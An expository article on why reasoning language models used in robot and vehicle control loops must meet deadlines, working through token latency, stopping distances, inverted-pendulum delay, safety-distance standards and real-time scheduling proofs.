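# Deadlines as safety constraints for slow reasoning models in control loops

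## Control loops and where a reasoning model spends its time

A control loop is the repeated cycle in which a machine senses its surroundings, decides what to do, and acts. Loops vary in speed, from a slow one in a thermostat to a fast one in an aircraft autopilot. Engineers call the acting step actuation, which can be physical, such as braking a wheel, or digital, such as placing an order. The loop's latency is the time from an observation to the action based on it. The deadline is the latest moment at which a result is still useful or safe to rely on.

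Developers now use language models for the deciding step of such loops, because these models can interpret instructions and unfamiliar scenes that a fixed formula cannot. Some of them write at length before they answer. This can cause a failure that has little to do with the quality of the model's judgement, in which the machine picks the right action but carries it out too late.

### One robot, three speeds

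Mobile robots illustrate the problem. In *Ground Slow, Move Fast*, Wei, Wan and colleagues (2025) describe DualVLN, a system that follows written instructions to steer a robot through buildings. It runs three programs side by side. The lowest is a controller that keeps the robot on its path. It runs at about 200 Hz, or once every 5 milliseconds, according to the robot navigation paper *Embodied Agents Take Control* (2026). Above it, a movement model runs at 30 Hz, or once every 33 milliseconds, and turns the newest camera image into a short path. The top program is a planner that runs at 2 Hz. It uses the instructions and the robot's recent camera images to pick the spot in the image that the robot should head for next.

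The speeds differ because some parts of the job change faster than others. A walking robot can lose its footing in a fraction of a second and a person can step into the corridor in about one second, but the instruction to turn left after the kitchen stays the same for the whole trip. *ABot-N1* (2026), which presents another navigation system of this type, criticizes single-model designs for forcing slow reasoning about meaning and fast control of movement into one update cycle.

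On each run, DualVLN's planner writes only a pair of pixel coordinates or an order to turn or tilt the view by 15 degrees. ABot-N1's planner writes out what the instruction requires, which objects in view matter and how to behave around people before it gives its target pixels. A few hundred words of such text can take several seconds to generate, and in five seconds a controller running at 200 Hz completes a thousand cycles.

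Both planners are vision-language models (VLMs), language models that also take images as input. A vision-language-action model (VLA) turns images and instructions into robot or vehicle movements. Many VLAs for navigation produce one small move per run, such as a quarter of a metre forward. Wei and colleagues object that the robot depends on frequent calls to a large model and moves jerkily. If each call took half a second, a robot that moved a quarter of a metre per call could not average more than half a metre per second.

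Designers can work around this with action chunks, short sequences of future movements that a model produces in one run. DualVLN's movement model produces 32 waypoints at a time. A chunk keeps the robot moving between runs, but its later movements are based on an older observation of the room. A decision is stale when the observation behind it no longer describes the world. The longer a model takes, the more likely its decision is to be stale by the time the robot receives it.

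### How a language model uses time

Language models handle text as tokens, units of about a word or part of one, and they answer in two stages. *From Attention to Disaggregation* (2025), an account of how engineers run these models, explains that the first stage, prefill, processes all the input tokens in one parallel pass and stores intermediate results for later use. Graphics chips are built for parallel work, so a long input takes less time than its length suggests.

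Decode is the stage in which the model generates its answer, one token at a time, because each token depends on all the ones before it. For each token, the hardware also has to load the model's weights, the billions of numbers fixed by training, from memory. *SiFAR* (2026), a paper on speeding up decode, notes that this memory traffic limits decode speed and that the time per token dominates total latency in many applications.

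Engineers track the two stages with two figures. The time to first token runs from the request to the first piece of output. As *Disaggregated LLM Inference in Space* (2026) points out, it can include queuing and network delays as well as prefill. The time per output token is the average gap between tokens after that, and a gap of 10 milliseconds means 100 tokens a second. Decode time then follows from a simple product:

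decode time ≈ number of tokens × time per token

At 10 milliseconds per token, a reply of 20 tokens takes 0.2 seconds and a reply of 2,000 tokens takes 20 seconds. A robot moving at one metre per second covers 20 centimetres during the short reply and 20 metres during the long one. Better hardware shrinks both times and leaves the ratio between them at a hundred. (Prefill narrows the gap in total latency somewhat. If it adds 0.3 seconds to each reply, the totals are 0.5 and 20.3 seconds, a ratio of about forty.)

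By the same arithmetic, the 5-millisecond cycle of the controller in the robot above is too short to generate a single token. The movement model's 33-millisecond cycle would fit three tokens, which helps explain why DualVLN generates its paths with a different kind of model that does not write them out token by token. The planner's half-second cycle would fit fifty tokens, or about two sentences, if prefill took no time.

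Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, tested the product rule against measured running times. They had language models play simple games through DeepSeek's public interface and fitted a straight line to running time against token count. Each generated token added 0.047 seconds to a constant of about 335 seconds, and the line explained 99.9% of the variation in running time. At that rate, 20 tokens add about one second and 2,000 add a little over a minute and a half. The fit supports using tokens as a stand-in for time. It is weaker evidence about any single reply, because a total over many tokens averages out the occasional slow reply, which may be the one that matters in a control loop.

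### Reasoning models and test-time compute

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long chain of thought before it answers. Wen and colleagues, who call these "thinking models", specify that the training uses reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever earned a reward in the model's attempts. If asked whether a robot should stop, an ordinary model might reply in 20 tokens, while a reasoning model might write 2,000 tokens about the scene before giving the same reply.

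The extra work is a form of test-time compute, which is computation done while a model answers rather than while its developers train it. People use it because it improves results on difficult problems. Wen and colleagues agree that it does, but add that it lengthens the wait considerably and that current reasoning models often think far longer than a question needs. Some methods add less delay by running test-time compute in parallel, for instance by generating several answers at once and choosing among them. A single chain of thought cannot be shortened this way, because the model must generate each token before it can start the next.

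In a control loop, reasoning has to share the available time with the other steps. The camera has to deliver an image, the model has to process it, and the brakes need time to work once they receive the command. The time left for one computation is its time budget. If a planner has a budget of half a second, 2,000 tokens of reasoning at 10 milliseconds each would take 20 seconds, or 40 times the budget.

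### A world that waits and a world that moves

None of this matters much in the settings where developers usually train and test reasoning models. A mathematics problem does not change while the model works on it, and neither does a code repository that nobody else is editing. Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, call such environments synchronous and contrast them with real-time environments, which change whether or not the agent has acted. Their pseudocode for the agent loop differs by only a few lines between the two.

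In the synchronous loop, the program gives the model the history so far and waits until the model has finished reasoning and chosen an action. The program then applies the action, computes the next state of the environment, adds it to the history and starts again. The loop does not account for time, so the environment stays the same while the model reasons, whether the model writes ten tokens or ten thousand.

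The real-time loop adds a fixed update interval. The program starts the model, waits for that interval and checks whether an action is ready. If one is ready, the program applies it. Otherwise, it applies a null action, which means the agent does nothing. The environment advances to the next state in either case.

Schneider and colleagues observe that the real-time loop becomes the synchronous one when the interval is long enough. Whether a task is real-time therefore depends on the model as well as the task. If the world changes every ten seconds, a model that answers in one second will usually finish before the next change, while the world will change about six times before a model that needs a minute can answer.

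The null action allows a kind of error that cannot occur in a synchronous environment. Schneider and colleagues distinguish logic errors, where the agent reasons badly and takes a harmful action, from real-time errors, which they call "failure by inaction". In their example from Frogger, a game about getting a frog across lanes of traffic, the agent makes a logic error if it moves the frog in front of a visible car, and a real-time error if a car hits the waiting frog while the model is still reasoning about the best route. When they tested a model trained only in the synchronous version on an unfamiliar Frogger task, it made no logic errors, but at the shortest interval it lost every game to real-time errors.

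Late answers can also be harmful. In ordinary training, the model receives a new observation only after it acts, so it keeps reasoning about the state it started from. Schneider and colleagues call this the stale state problem. For example, a car may enter a clear route while the model is still reasoning.

The games of Wen and colleagues work the same way, except that a default action replaces the null one. In two of their three games, the default is to keep moving in the previous direction. Waiting is therefore a decision here too, and sometimes a bad one, because a snake heading for a wall will hit it unless an answer comes in time.

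Both groups count time in tokens, which makes their results independent of hardware but also lets them choose how fast the game moves. Schneider and colleagues advance their games every 50 to 400 tokens. Wen and colleagues allow 4,000 to 32,000, and at the speed they measured, 8,000 tokens take about six minutes. Designers can't choose the pace for a robot that is climbing stairs or avoiding an oncoming car. The games are therefore good evidence that a moving world changes which agents succeed, but they can't reliably be used to estimate how much reasoning a particular robot would have time for.

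### Correct and on time

Long before language models existed, engineers had a standard for such cases from real-time computing, the study of computer systems that must respond to outside events within set times. The usual reference is John Stankovic's 1988 article, *Misconceptions about Real-Time Computing*. In *What is Predictability for Real-Time Systems?*, Stankovic and Ramamritham (1990) gave the definition that the field still uses, which is that the correctness of a real-time system depends on both the logical result of a computation and when the computer produces it. Buttazzo (2011) writes in *Hard Real-Time Computing Systems*, a standard textbook, that in critical applications a result that comes after its deadline is "not only late but wrong".

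By this standard, a correct decision after the deadline is a failure. Suppose a planner takes 20 seconds to conclude that a robot must stop before the stairs, but the robot reaches them after 15. The robot falls even if the planner's reasoning would get full marks from an examiner who graded only the text.

Making the model faster does not guarantee that it will meet every deadline. Stankovic's article treats the idea that real-time computing is just fast computing as a misconception. As Buttazzo summarises the argument, fast computing aims to reduce the average response time of a set of tasks, while real-time computing aims to meet the timing requirement of each task. Some responses can be late even when the average is low, which Buttazzo illustrates with a story from Stankovic's notes about a man who drowned crossing a stream with an average depth of six inches. Whether a system is fast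 enough also depends on the environment it operates in.

A real-time system needs to be predictable. For Stankovic and Ramamritham, this means that someone can show, demonstrate or prove that the system meets its requirements, given stated assumptions about failures and workload. A timing guarantee holds only under those assumptions. In one of their examples, an assembly line can handle five items per minute, and the system fails if more arrive.

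A reasoning model fits this standard badly because its decode time is the number of tokens multiplied by the time per token, and both can vary. The number of tokens depends on the question and on the path the reasoning takes. Developers can try to limit it, but Wen and colleagues report that the methods for doing so are still imprecise and that performance drops when the limit is far too tight. The time per token depends on what else the hardware is doing. *Disaggregated LLM Inference in Space* explains that a long prefill for one request can delay the decode steps of another on the same chip. Most serving software also processes several users' requests together, which according to *SiFAR* raises total output but increases latency, so the same model can take longer to write the same answer when more people are using it.

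## What makes a decision too late

Stankovic and Ramamritham count a correct result that arrives after its deadline as a failure, but some of these failures are much worse than others. A car that brakes a second late can kill someone, but the same delay in a phone assistant only annoys the caller. Engineers distinguish these cases by how useful a result still is after its deadline.

### Hard, firm and soft deadlines

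Deadlines usually fall into three classes: soft, firm and hard. *Scheduling Data-Intensive Workloads in Large-Scale Distributed Systems* (2025), a survey of how to run large computing jobs, defines them by how a result's usefulness changes over time. A result that misses a soft deadline keeps some value, which shrinks as the delay grows. A result that misses a firm deadline is useless, like a video frame that arrives too late to play. A result that misses a hard deadline is also useless, and the miss has catastrophic consequences.

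*Ideal Reformulation of Belief Networks* (2013), a paper on choosing how to compute when time is short, writes the value of a result as a step:

V(t) = k if t ≤ a, and 0 otherwise

Suppose a result has a fixed value k if it arrives by the deadline, however early, and no value if it arrives late. The expected value of running a computation is then k times the probability that it finishes in time. If a careful method is worth 10 but finishes in time on only 70% of runs, its expected value is 7, so a cruder method worth 8 that always finishes in time is the better choice.

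This step function assigns no penalty to a missed deadline. *A Framework for Automated Competitive Analysis of On-line Scheduling of Firm-Deadline Tasks* (2014) treats firm deadlines the same way, so a late job adds no value but does no harm. The scheduler, the program that decides what runs next, is designed to maximize total value, so it may drop one job to finish two others that are each worth as much. Hard deadlines don't allow this. In the model described in *Real-Time scheduling* (2015), each task has a relative deadline, the longest permissible delay between the event that starts the task and its completion. A design is acceptable only if every run of every task meets its deadline.

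How strict a deadline is depends on what people care about as well as on the clock. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* describes a deadline, despite its appearance as a feature of the environment, as mainly a constraint on the utility function, the rule that assigns a value to each outcome. The paper calls the "starter's pistol" the opposite of a deadline because its time limit concerns acting too early. A car that fails to brake will reach a cardboard box at the same moment as it would reach a child standing in the same place. The deadline for braking is hard if the object is a child but barely matters if it is a box.

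### Four late results

Real cases fit the three classes only roughly. A car that brakes slightly too late still hits the obstacle, but more slowly than if it had not braked at all. The deadline is hard because missing it can kill people, but the late brake command keeps much of its value, so the car should still carry it out.

A late auction bid is a better match for its class, which is firm. Once the auction has closed, the bid has no effect, and the bidder is no worse off than someone who never bid, as long as the bidder can do without the item. If a trading program had to buy shares that its owner must deliver the same afternoon, missing the auction could ruin the owner, even though the late bid would still have no effect.

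Answering a caller late is usually a soft failure. *Time-Critical Reasoning* (2013), which studies decisions whose value depends on when someone makes them, uses the word "urgency" for a cost that rises steadily with delay. It also describes uncertain deadlines, where nobody knows the exact moment in advance but it is possible to assign probabilities. Callers impose both, since they grow annoyed and at some point hang up. Suppose they hang up at moments spread evenly between 10 and 30 seconds. An answer after 15 seconds then reaches three-quarters of them, and an answer after 25 seconds reaches a quarter. Each caller sets a firm deadline, but the average over all callers declines smoothly, as it does for a soft one. (If the caller is reporting a heart attack, the same delay can be fatal.)

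None of the three classes quite covers a late command that has become harmful. Suppose a vehicle is approaching a cyclist on the right of the lane, and its planner decides to steer left. By the time the command arrives, the cyclist has crossed to the left, so the command would steer the vehicle into them. The command's value is now negative, meaning that no command would have been better. The harm from a late brake command comes from not braking sooner, but here it would come from carrying out the command, so the vehicle should discard it.

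So a designer cannot decide what the machine should do with a command from its lateness alone. A command to brake is worth following at any time before the crash, but a command to steer left becomes dangerous as soon as the cyclist moves, even if it meets its deadline.

### Lateness, staleness, jitter and slowness

A result is late if it misses its deadline, and stale if it is based on an outdated observation. A long computation often makes a result both late and stale, but a result can be one without the other. If a planner has half a second to answer and answers in 0.4 seconds, using a camera image that was already three seconds old, the answer is on time but may well be stale. If it takes 0.6 seconds to report a wall ahead, the answer is late but not stale, because the wall is still there.

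*Misconceptions About Real-Time Databases* (Stankovic, Son and Hansson, 1999) calls a transaction correct only if it meets its timing constraints and uses valid data. If a sensor value enters the database at time T with a validity interval of t, the system has to replace it by T + t, after which the old value is useless "or even dangerous". Readings used together also have to come from about the same time. Comparing the temperature and pressure of a chemical process is of little use if one reading is much older than the other. Running a transaction faster does not make it correct if its data is obsolete.

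*EDGEPACE* (Mei, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same distinction to language models on small computers such as those in phones and robots. In its setup, ordinary software processes the camera images and a language model interprets the results. At 30 images per second, the software has a deadline of about 33 milliseconds for each image. The language model's output has a freshness window, usually seconds long, which starts when the camera takes the image. Preparing the input, waiting for the processor, running the model and delivering the answer all use up part of this window.

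They tested two ordinary scheduling rules on one such computer with four cameras attached. When the computer handled jobs in order of arrival, only 3.56% of the camera jobs missed their deadlines, but the language model slowed to 1.6 tokens per second and all its outputs expired. When the computer took the shortest job first, the model reached 5.61 tokens per second, above the 2.5 it needed to keep its outputs fresh, but 15.56% of the camera jobs were late. A designer who compared only missed camera deadlines would have chosen the first rule, even though it made all the model's outputs useless.

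A slow model can also make other programs late. When Mei and colleagues ran a small language model beside the four-camera task, the two competed for the same memory, which raised the share of late camera jobs to 18.33%. Their scheduler pauses the model when the cameras need the memory and resumes it before its window closes. In their tests, it delivered every output inside its window. But they set the window for each task themselves, so the result depends on how accurately they estimated how long a scene stays the same.

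Jitter is variation in latency from one cycle to the next. Engineers can design a controller around a delay that is always 50 milliseconds, because they can predict how far the machine will move in that time. A delay that varies between 10 and 90 milliseconds has the same average but is much harder to plan for.

Whether a decision is too late depends on both the model's latency and how fast its surroundings change. A model that takes 30 seconds to adjust the heating in a greenhouse is slow, but the greenhouse takes many minutes to cool down, so the adjustment comes in time. In many machines, the rate of change follows from simple physics.

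### Stopping distance

Suppose a vehicle travels at speed v towards a stationary obstacle at distance d, and its brakes slow it at a constant rate a. Braking to a halt takes a distance of v²/2a. The vehicle covers whatever distance remains at full speed, and everything that comes before braking has to happen in that time:

time left to decide = (d − v²/2a) / v

For an obstacle 50 metres away and brakes that slow the vehicle by 8 metres per second every second, which is hard braking on a dry road, the formula gives these values:

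| Speed | Braking distance | Time left to decide |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s (18 km/h) | 1.6 m | 9.7 s |
| 10 m/s (36 km/h) | 6.3 m | 4.4 s |
| 20 m/s (72 km/h) | 25 m | 1.25 s |
| 25 m/s (90 km/h) | 39 m | 0.44 s |
| 28.3 m/s (102 km/h) | 50 m | 0 s |

Driving slower gives the model more time to think. Halving the speed from 20 to 10 metres per second increases the available time from 1.25 to 4.4 seconds, a factor of 3.5, because the vehicle takes twice as long to cover each metre and needs a quarter of the braking distance. At 10 milliseconds per token, the model could generate about 440 tokens instead of 125, if the camera and brakes added no delay. The 2,000-token chain of thought from the earlier example takes 20 seconds, so the vehicle could travel no faster than about 2.5 metres per second, the pace of a slow jog.

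The formula also gives the impact speed when a brake command is late. If braking starts a time δ after the deadline, the vehicle hits the obstacle at √(2avδ), up to its full speed. For a vehicle travelling at 20 metres per second, the impact speed is 5.7 metres per second if the command is a tenth of a second late and 12.6 if it is half a second late. Impact speed rises fastest just after the deadline. A late command still reduces it until the delay reaches 1.25 seconds, when the vehicle hits the obstacle without having braked.

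All of this assumes the designer knows d and a. On a wet road the brakes might manage only 4 metres per second every second, so stopping from 20 metres per second would take the full 50 metres and leave no time for reasoning. The distance is just as uncertain, because a child can step out from behind a parked car at 20 metres as easily as at 50. *Time-Critical Reasoning* calls this an uncertain deadline. To be safe, the designer has to plan for the early end of its range.

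### Errors that grow while the controller waits

A car that coasts along an empty road loses nothing while it waits for a decision. Other machines get into worse trouble with every moment of delay. The textbook example is an inverted pendulum, a weight on top of a stick that someone has to keep upright by moving the base. The further it leans, the faster it falls. For small angles, a lean grows during a delay τ by the factor

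e^(pτ)

where p measures how unstable the system is. Stein (2003), a control engineer who worked on aircraft at Honeywell, gives the value for a pendulum with all its mass at the end as p = √(g/L), where g is the acceleration of gravity and L the length. For a length of 1 metre, p is about 3.1 per second. A delay of 0.1 seconds multiplies the lean by about 1.4, and a delay of 1 second multiplies it by about 23. (The factor describes the growing part of the motion. A pendulum released from rest starts more gently and reaches about half that after one second.)

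The growth becomes a deadline because motors and muscles have limited strength. Stein points out that a controller with bounded force can rescue an unstable system only if the error is not yet too large. If e₀ is the present error and E is the largest that the controller can still correct, the time left is

ln(E/e₀) / p

If a 1-metre pendulum leans by 1 degree and is recoverable up to 10 degrees, the controller has about 0.74 seconds before the lean becomes unrecoverable. Better balance beforehand helps little, since holding the lean to half a degree would add only 0.22 seconds.

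A better controller cannot remove the problem either. *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing* (Leong and Doyle, 2016) proves that, with a total delay τ between measurement and action, the worst-case amplification of measurement noise is at least e^(pτ) for any controller. The paper uses 0.3 seconds as a typical delay for a person balancing a stick by eye. With a 1-metre stick, the person's errors in seeing its position are then amplified at least 2.6 times in the worst case. A shorter stick has a larger p, so it is harder to balance, which readers can test with an extendable pointer.

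A common type of controller, which reacts to the stick's lean and to how fast the lean is changing, cannot balance a stick below a certain length. *Virtual stick balancing* gives this minimum as ¾gτ², where τ is the delay. The minimum is about 7 centimetres for a delay of 0.1 seconds, more than 7 metres for 1 second, and almost 3 kilometres for the 20 seconds of a long chain of thought. The exact constant depends on the apparatus. *Intermittent Feedback-Control Strategy for Stabilizing Inverted Pendulum on Manually Controlled Cart* puts the longest tolerable delay for its half-metre pendulum at 0.226 seconds. Estimates of the human delay run from 0.08 to 0.22 seconds, so people can balance it, but at the highest estimate they are barely within the limit.

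Engineers sometimes make machines unstable on purpose. The X-29, an American research aircraft with forward-swept wings, was unstable at low speeds so that it could fly efficiently at supersonic speeds. Stein reports a p of up to 6 per second. At that rate, an error doubles about every 0.12 seconds and grows about 400-fold in one second. Flying the X-29 by hand would have been like balancing a 30-centimetre stick, so the pilots depended on computers that updated their commands 80 times a second.

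### Delay in a stable loop

Delay can also make a control loop overcorrect, even if the loop works well without it. When shower water takes several seconds to respond to the tap, the person adjusting it tends to turn the tap too far, find the water too hot, then turn it back too far and find the water too cold. This happens because each correction would have been right for the temperature a few seconds earlier.

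Engineers measure how much of this a loop can take by following a repeating disturbance around it. A delay of τ seconds shifts a wave of frequency ω by an angle of ωτ. If the total shift grows large enough, a correction that should oppose the error arrives when the error has changed sign, and it pushes the error further. What matters is the shift at the crossover frequency, where the loop returns a disturbance at exactly its original size. The phase margin is the extra shift that the loop can tolerate at that frequency. The delay margin, the longest extra delay before the loop becomes unstable, follows by division:

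delay margin = phase margin / crossover frequency

The course notes *Delay and delay margin* work through an example of a loop with a phase margin of 85 degrees, or 1.48 radians, and a crossover frequency of 5 radians per second. Its delay margin is 0.296 seconds. When the controller reacts one-tenth as strongly to each error, the delay margin rises to 3.49 seconds. The weaker reaction lets the loop tolerate a longer delay, but it also corrects errors more slowly.

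The delay margin applies to delay that occurs in every cycle. A single command that arrives half a second late will not make this loop unstable, but a model that adds half a second to every command will.

How large the delay margin can be depends on the machine. If the machine is stable when left alone, a controller that does nothing tolerates any delay. If it instead runs away exponentially or keeps swinging without settling, the margin has an upper limit for all linear controllers whose rule stays the same over time, as Middleton and Miller (2007) prove in *On the Achievable Delay Margin Using LTI Control for Unstable Plants*. Earlier work they cite shows that controllers whose rule varies over time can in theory reach any margin. A large delay margin does not guarantee good control, and Middleton and Miller warn that the controllers they use to approach their limit may perform too poorly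 for practical use.

### Reaction time as floor space

Factories have long had to turn reaction times into safety rules. A robot arm behind a light curtain has to stop before a person who walks through the curtain can reach it, so the curtain has to stand far enough away. The rule for how far comes from the standard ISO 13855, which the International Organization for Standardization revised in ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024). Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide from a maker of safety equipment, gives the current formula:

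S = (K × T) + D + Z

S is the separation distance between the sensor's boundary and the danger zone. K is the speed at which people approach, 1.6 metres per second for walking and 2 metres per second for a moving hand or arm. T is the overall response time, from the moment the sensor triggers until the machine reaches its safe state. D allows for how far someone can reach past the boundary before the sensor reacts, and Z covers measurement errors and similar uncertainties.

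DGUV's *3D detection zone* (2026), from the German accident insurers' association, works through an example of a robot with a camera system above it. With a response time of 0.3 seconds, a walking person covers 0.48 metres before the robot stops. The association adds 0.85 metres for an outstretched arm and 0.12 metres for the limits of the sensor, which makes 1.45 metres. Once the factory has marked out that boundary, detection, computation and braking together can take no more than 0.3 seconds. Every additional second would push the boundary out by 1.6 metres, so twenty seconds of reasoning would add 32 metres, more space than many workshops have.

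Engineers who measure T on a new machine use the highest of ten measurements, not the average, according to Drives and Controls' *safety standard en iso 13855*. This is sensible for a mechanical brake, which takes about the same time on every stop. But a reasoning model might write 200 tokens in each of ten tests and 5,000 for an unusual scene, so the highest of ten measurements would be a poor estimate of its longest response time.

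The rule also depends on assumptions about how people move. ISO excludes running, jumping and falling from the standard's scope, but someone running at 5 metres per second covers 1.5 metres in 0.3 seconds, slightly more than the whole separation distance in the German example. A factory can forbid running, but designers of robots for hospital corridors or pavements have to allow for it. For machines that work close to people, the standard describes speed and separation control, in which the machine slows down or changes its path as a person approaches, so that it needs less distance as the gap closes.

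### Why lateness is a safety failure

One could accept all of this and still file lateness under performance, next to fuel consumption and noise. The case against doing so has four premises:

1. A machine is safe against a hazard only if, under stated conditions, something keeps that hazard from causing harm.
2. In some situations, only an action that starts before a certain moment can do this.
3. The machine relies on one computation to bring about that action, and nothing else will act in its place.
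4. The computation finishes after that moment.

It follows that nothing keeps the hazard from causing harm, and the machine is unsafe in that situation, however good the answer is.

The first premise defines safety, and few engineers would dispute it. The examples of the stopping distance, the falling pendulum and the light curtain all support the second. It also seems to hold widely, since Stankovic, in *Strategic Directions in Real-Time and Embedded Systems*, counts almost all safety-critical systems as real-time systems. The third premise depends on the design, and a designer can make it false by adding a fast fallback that acts when the main computation is late. The fourth has to be established by measurement or proof.

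Lateness is a safety problem and not just a performance problem, even when a faster chip would cure it, because the classification depends on what happens when a part falls short. Weak brakes are likewise a safety defect in a car that cannot stop in time, even though stronger brakes would fix it.

Many late decisions do no harm. *The Importance, Design and Implementation of a Middleware for Networked Control Systems* (2009) notes that an occasional missed deadline in a soft real-time system is not catastrophic, though frequent misses may hurt performance. Even a controller that keeps an inverted pendulum from falling can miss a few deadlines. If it runs at 200 Hz and misses one cycle, a 1-metre pendulum leans about 1.6% further than it would have, and the next command can correct that. After 200 consecutive missed cycles, or one second, the error has grown 23-fold.

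The objection is correct that a late result is not always a safety failure, and this is consistent with the argument. Where the second premise is false, as with a late film recommendation, lateness affects only performance. But a system that has caused no harm may still be too slow to be safe. A car that takes three seconds to decide to brake will do no damage while the road ahead is clear, even though its decisions are always too slow for an obstacle at 50 metres. To find out whether lateness is dangerous, an engineer has to ask what would happen if the hazard were present. The light-curtain rule does this by assuming that someone is always about to walk in.

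The other main objection is that a machine can often wait safely. This is true of many machines, which is good news for slow models. A wheeled robot stopped in an empty storeroom can take a minute to choose which shelf to visit, and a software agent can leave a draft unsent until it has finished checking it. Such cases have no safety deadline, although people may still lose patience.

A machine can wait for a slow model only if it has a state in which waiting is safe, and it has to reach that state first. A car at 20 metres per second needs 25 metres to stop, so the decision to stop and wait for the model has the same 1.25-second deadline as any other decision to brake. A designer can give that decision to a faster program. The slow model then no longer has to meet the deadline, but the vehicle still does. Car engineers also set limits of this kind for faults, called fault-tolerant time intervals.

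Some machines have no safe way to wait. A walking robot falls if its controller pauses mid-step. Stein calls the controllers of unstable aircraft "flight critical", meaning that if the controller fails, "you eject or you die". The frog in Schneider and colleagues' game gets run over while it stands still, and a car that stops in the fast lane of a motorway replaces one hazard with another.

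## Scheduling theory and proofs that deadlines will be met

If a machine cannot safely wait, its designers need to know before it runs that every critical computation will finish in time. Tests alone cannot establish this, because they cover only the situations that arose during testing. Scheduling theory, the part of real-time computing that deals with programs sharing a processor, offers proofs based on a few numbers for each program. These proofs cover every way the programs can delay one another.

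### The periodic task model

In the standard model, a task is a program that the processor runs repeatedly, and each run is a job. The period T is the time between successive requests for the task. The execution time C is the longest a job can take when it has the processor to itself. In the simplest version, the deadline equals the period, so each job must finish before the next request arrives.

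Take a robot with one processor and three tasks, with times in milliseconds:

| Task | C | T | C/T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor loop | 1 | 5 | 0.2 |
| Perception | 10 | 50 | 0.2 |
| Model-based check | 40 | 100 | 0.4 |

The motor loop corrects the joints, perception processes camera images, and the check runs a small model that looks for hazards on the planned path. The last column gives the share of the processor each task needs. These shares add up to the utilization U, here 0.8.

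The schedulers in this section are preemptive, meaning they interrupt a running job when a more urgent one arrives and resume it later. A schedulability proof shows that no job will miss its deadline under a given scheduler, as long as the tasks keep to their stated timing figures. It does not show that those figures are right or that the jobs produce good answers.

### Liu and Layland's bounds

The theory's founding results come from Liu and Layland (1973), in *Scheduling Algorithms for Multiprogramming in a Hard-Real-Time Environment*. Layland worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, and one of their examples is a computer that points an antenna at a spacecraft. They consider a single processor and make five assumptions:

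- Requests for each task arrive at a constant interval.
- Each job must finish before the next request for the same task.
- No task has to wait for another task's request or result.
- Each task's run time is constant, or has a maximum that can stand in for it.
- Any other programs, such as start-up or recovery routines, have no hard deadlines.

Liu and Layland prove that when tasks have fixed priorities, a job takes longest to finish if it is requested at the same time as every higher-priority task. If a higher-priority request arrives later, moving it earlier can delay the job further but cannot speed it up. An engineer therefore has to check only the case where all these requests arrive together, called the critical instant, rather than every possible timing.

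The best fixed order gives the highest priority to the task with the shortest period. If any fixed order meets all the deadlines, this one, called rate-monotonic, does too. With n tasks in this order, every deadline holds if

U ≤ n(2^(1/n) − 1)

The limit is about 0.83 for two tasks and 0.78 for three, and it falls towards 0.69 as the number of tasks grows. A set of tasks within the limit will meet its deadlines, but a set that exceeds it may still meet them. The robot's utilization is 0.8, which exceeds the limit of 0.78, yet it meets all its deadlines. This is because each of its periods is a multiple of the shorter ones, which raises the limit to 1.

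Some combinations of periods waste processor time. In one of Liu and Layland's examples, three tasks have periods of 3, 4 and 5, and the first two each run for 1 unit per period. If the third runs for more than 1 unit, it misses its deadline, even though a run of 1 unit leaves the processor idle for more than a fifth of the time.

Priorities that change over time remove this waste. Under earliest deadline first, the scheduler always runs the job whose deadline is nearest, and all deadlines are met if and only if U ≤ 1. If U is above 1, the tasks need more processor time than is available. Liu and Layland prove the other direction by supposing that some job misses its deadline. They show that the processor must have been busy throughout the time before the miss, so the jobs due by that moment needed more time than was available, which is possible only if U is above 1. In the example with periods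 3, 4 and 5, the third task can now run for up to about 2.08 units.

Under earliest deadline first, one job that runs too long can make other tasks late. Suppose the robot's check takes 80 milliseconds instead of 40. The jobs due by the 100-millisecond mark then need 120 milliseconds, so 20 milliseconds of work is overdue at that point. Overdue work has an earlier deadline than any new request, so it runs first, and the next four runs of the motor loop all finish late. With fixed priorities, only the check would be late. Designers who doubt their execution times may prefer fixed priorities, which leave some capacity unused but let them choose which task finishes late.

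### Working out a response time

Utilization is a blunt test, because it ignores how the periods fit together. Response-time analysis instead works out how late each task can finish. The method goes back to Joseph and Pandya (1986), in *Finding Response Times in a Real-Time System*, and Audsley, Burns and colleagues (1993), in *Applying New Scheduling Theory to Static Priority Pre-emptive Scheduling*, extended it to less tidy systems. For a task with a fixed priority, the worst-case response time R satisfies

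R = C + Σ ⌈R/Tj⌉ Cj

The sum runs over all tasks j with higher priority, and the brackets mean rounding up. During a wait of length R, task j can make ⌈R/Tj⌉ requests, and each takes up to Cj. Since R stands on both sides, the engineer starts with a guess and repeats the calculation until the answer stops changing. For the robot's check it goes like this:

| Guess for R | Motor loop runs | Perception runs | New R |
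|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 8 | 1 | 40 + 8 + 10 = 58 |
| 58 | 12 | 2 | 40 + 12 + 20 = 72 |
| 72 | 15 | 2 | 40 + 15 + 20 = 75 |
| 75 | 15 | 2 | 40 + 15 + 20 = 75 |

So the check finishes after 75 milliseconds at worst, 25 milliseconds before its deadline. The same method gives worst-case times of 13 milliseconds for perception and 1 millisecond for the motor loop.

The check's execution time could grow to 60 milliseconds, and the check would finish exactly at its deadline of 100. At 61 it would miss. The motor loop and perception would still finish within 1 and 13 milliseconds and meet their deadlines, even if the check never finished, because its execution time does not appear in their sums.

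Lengthening one task can delay another by more than the added time. In an example from Audsley and colleagues, adding 2 time units to one task delays another by 4, because a third task runs once more during the extra wait.

The formula also assumes that the scheduler can interrupt the check at any moment. For cases where it can't, Audsley and colleagues add a blocking term, B, which is the longest time a lower-priority task can hold something a higher-priority task needs. The motor loop needs 1 millisecond out of every 5, so it can tolerate 4 milliseconds of blocking. If the check ran for 40 milliseconds and couldn't be interrupted, the motor loop would miss about eight deadlines in a row.

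Late inputs cause a different problem. In another of their examples, a high-priority task runs for 3 units every 12, and a lower-priority task needs 6 units within a deadline of 10. The formula gives the lower-priority task a response time of 9, which meets the deadline. But if the high-priority task sometimes has to wait up to 4 units for a message, one of its runs can start late and the next on time. Both runs can then delay the same job of the lower-priority task, which finishes after 12 units and misses its deadline. A robot's perception task that waits for camera images can make lower-priority tasks miss their deadlines in the same way.

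### Where the execution time comes from

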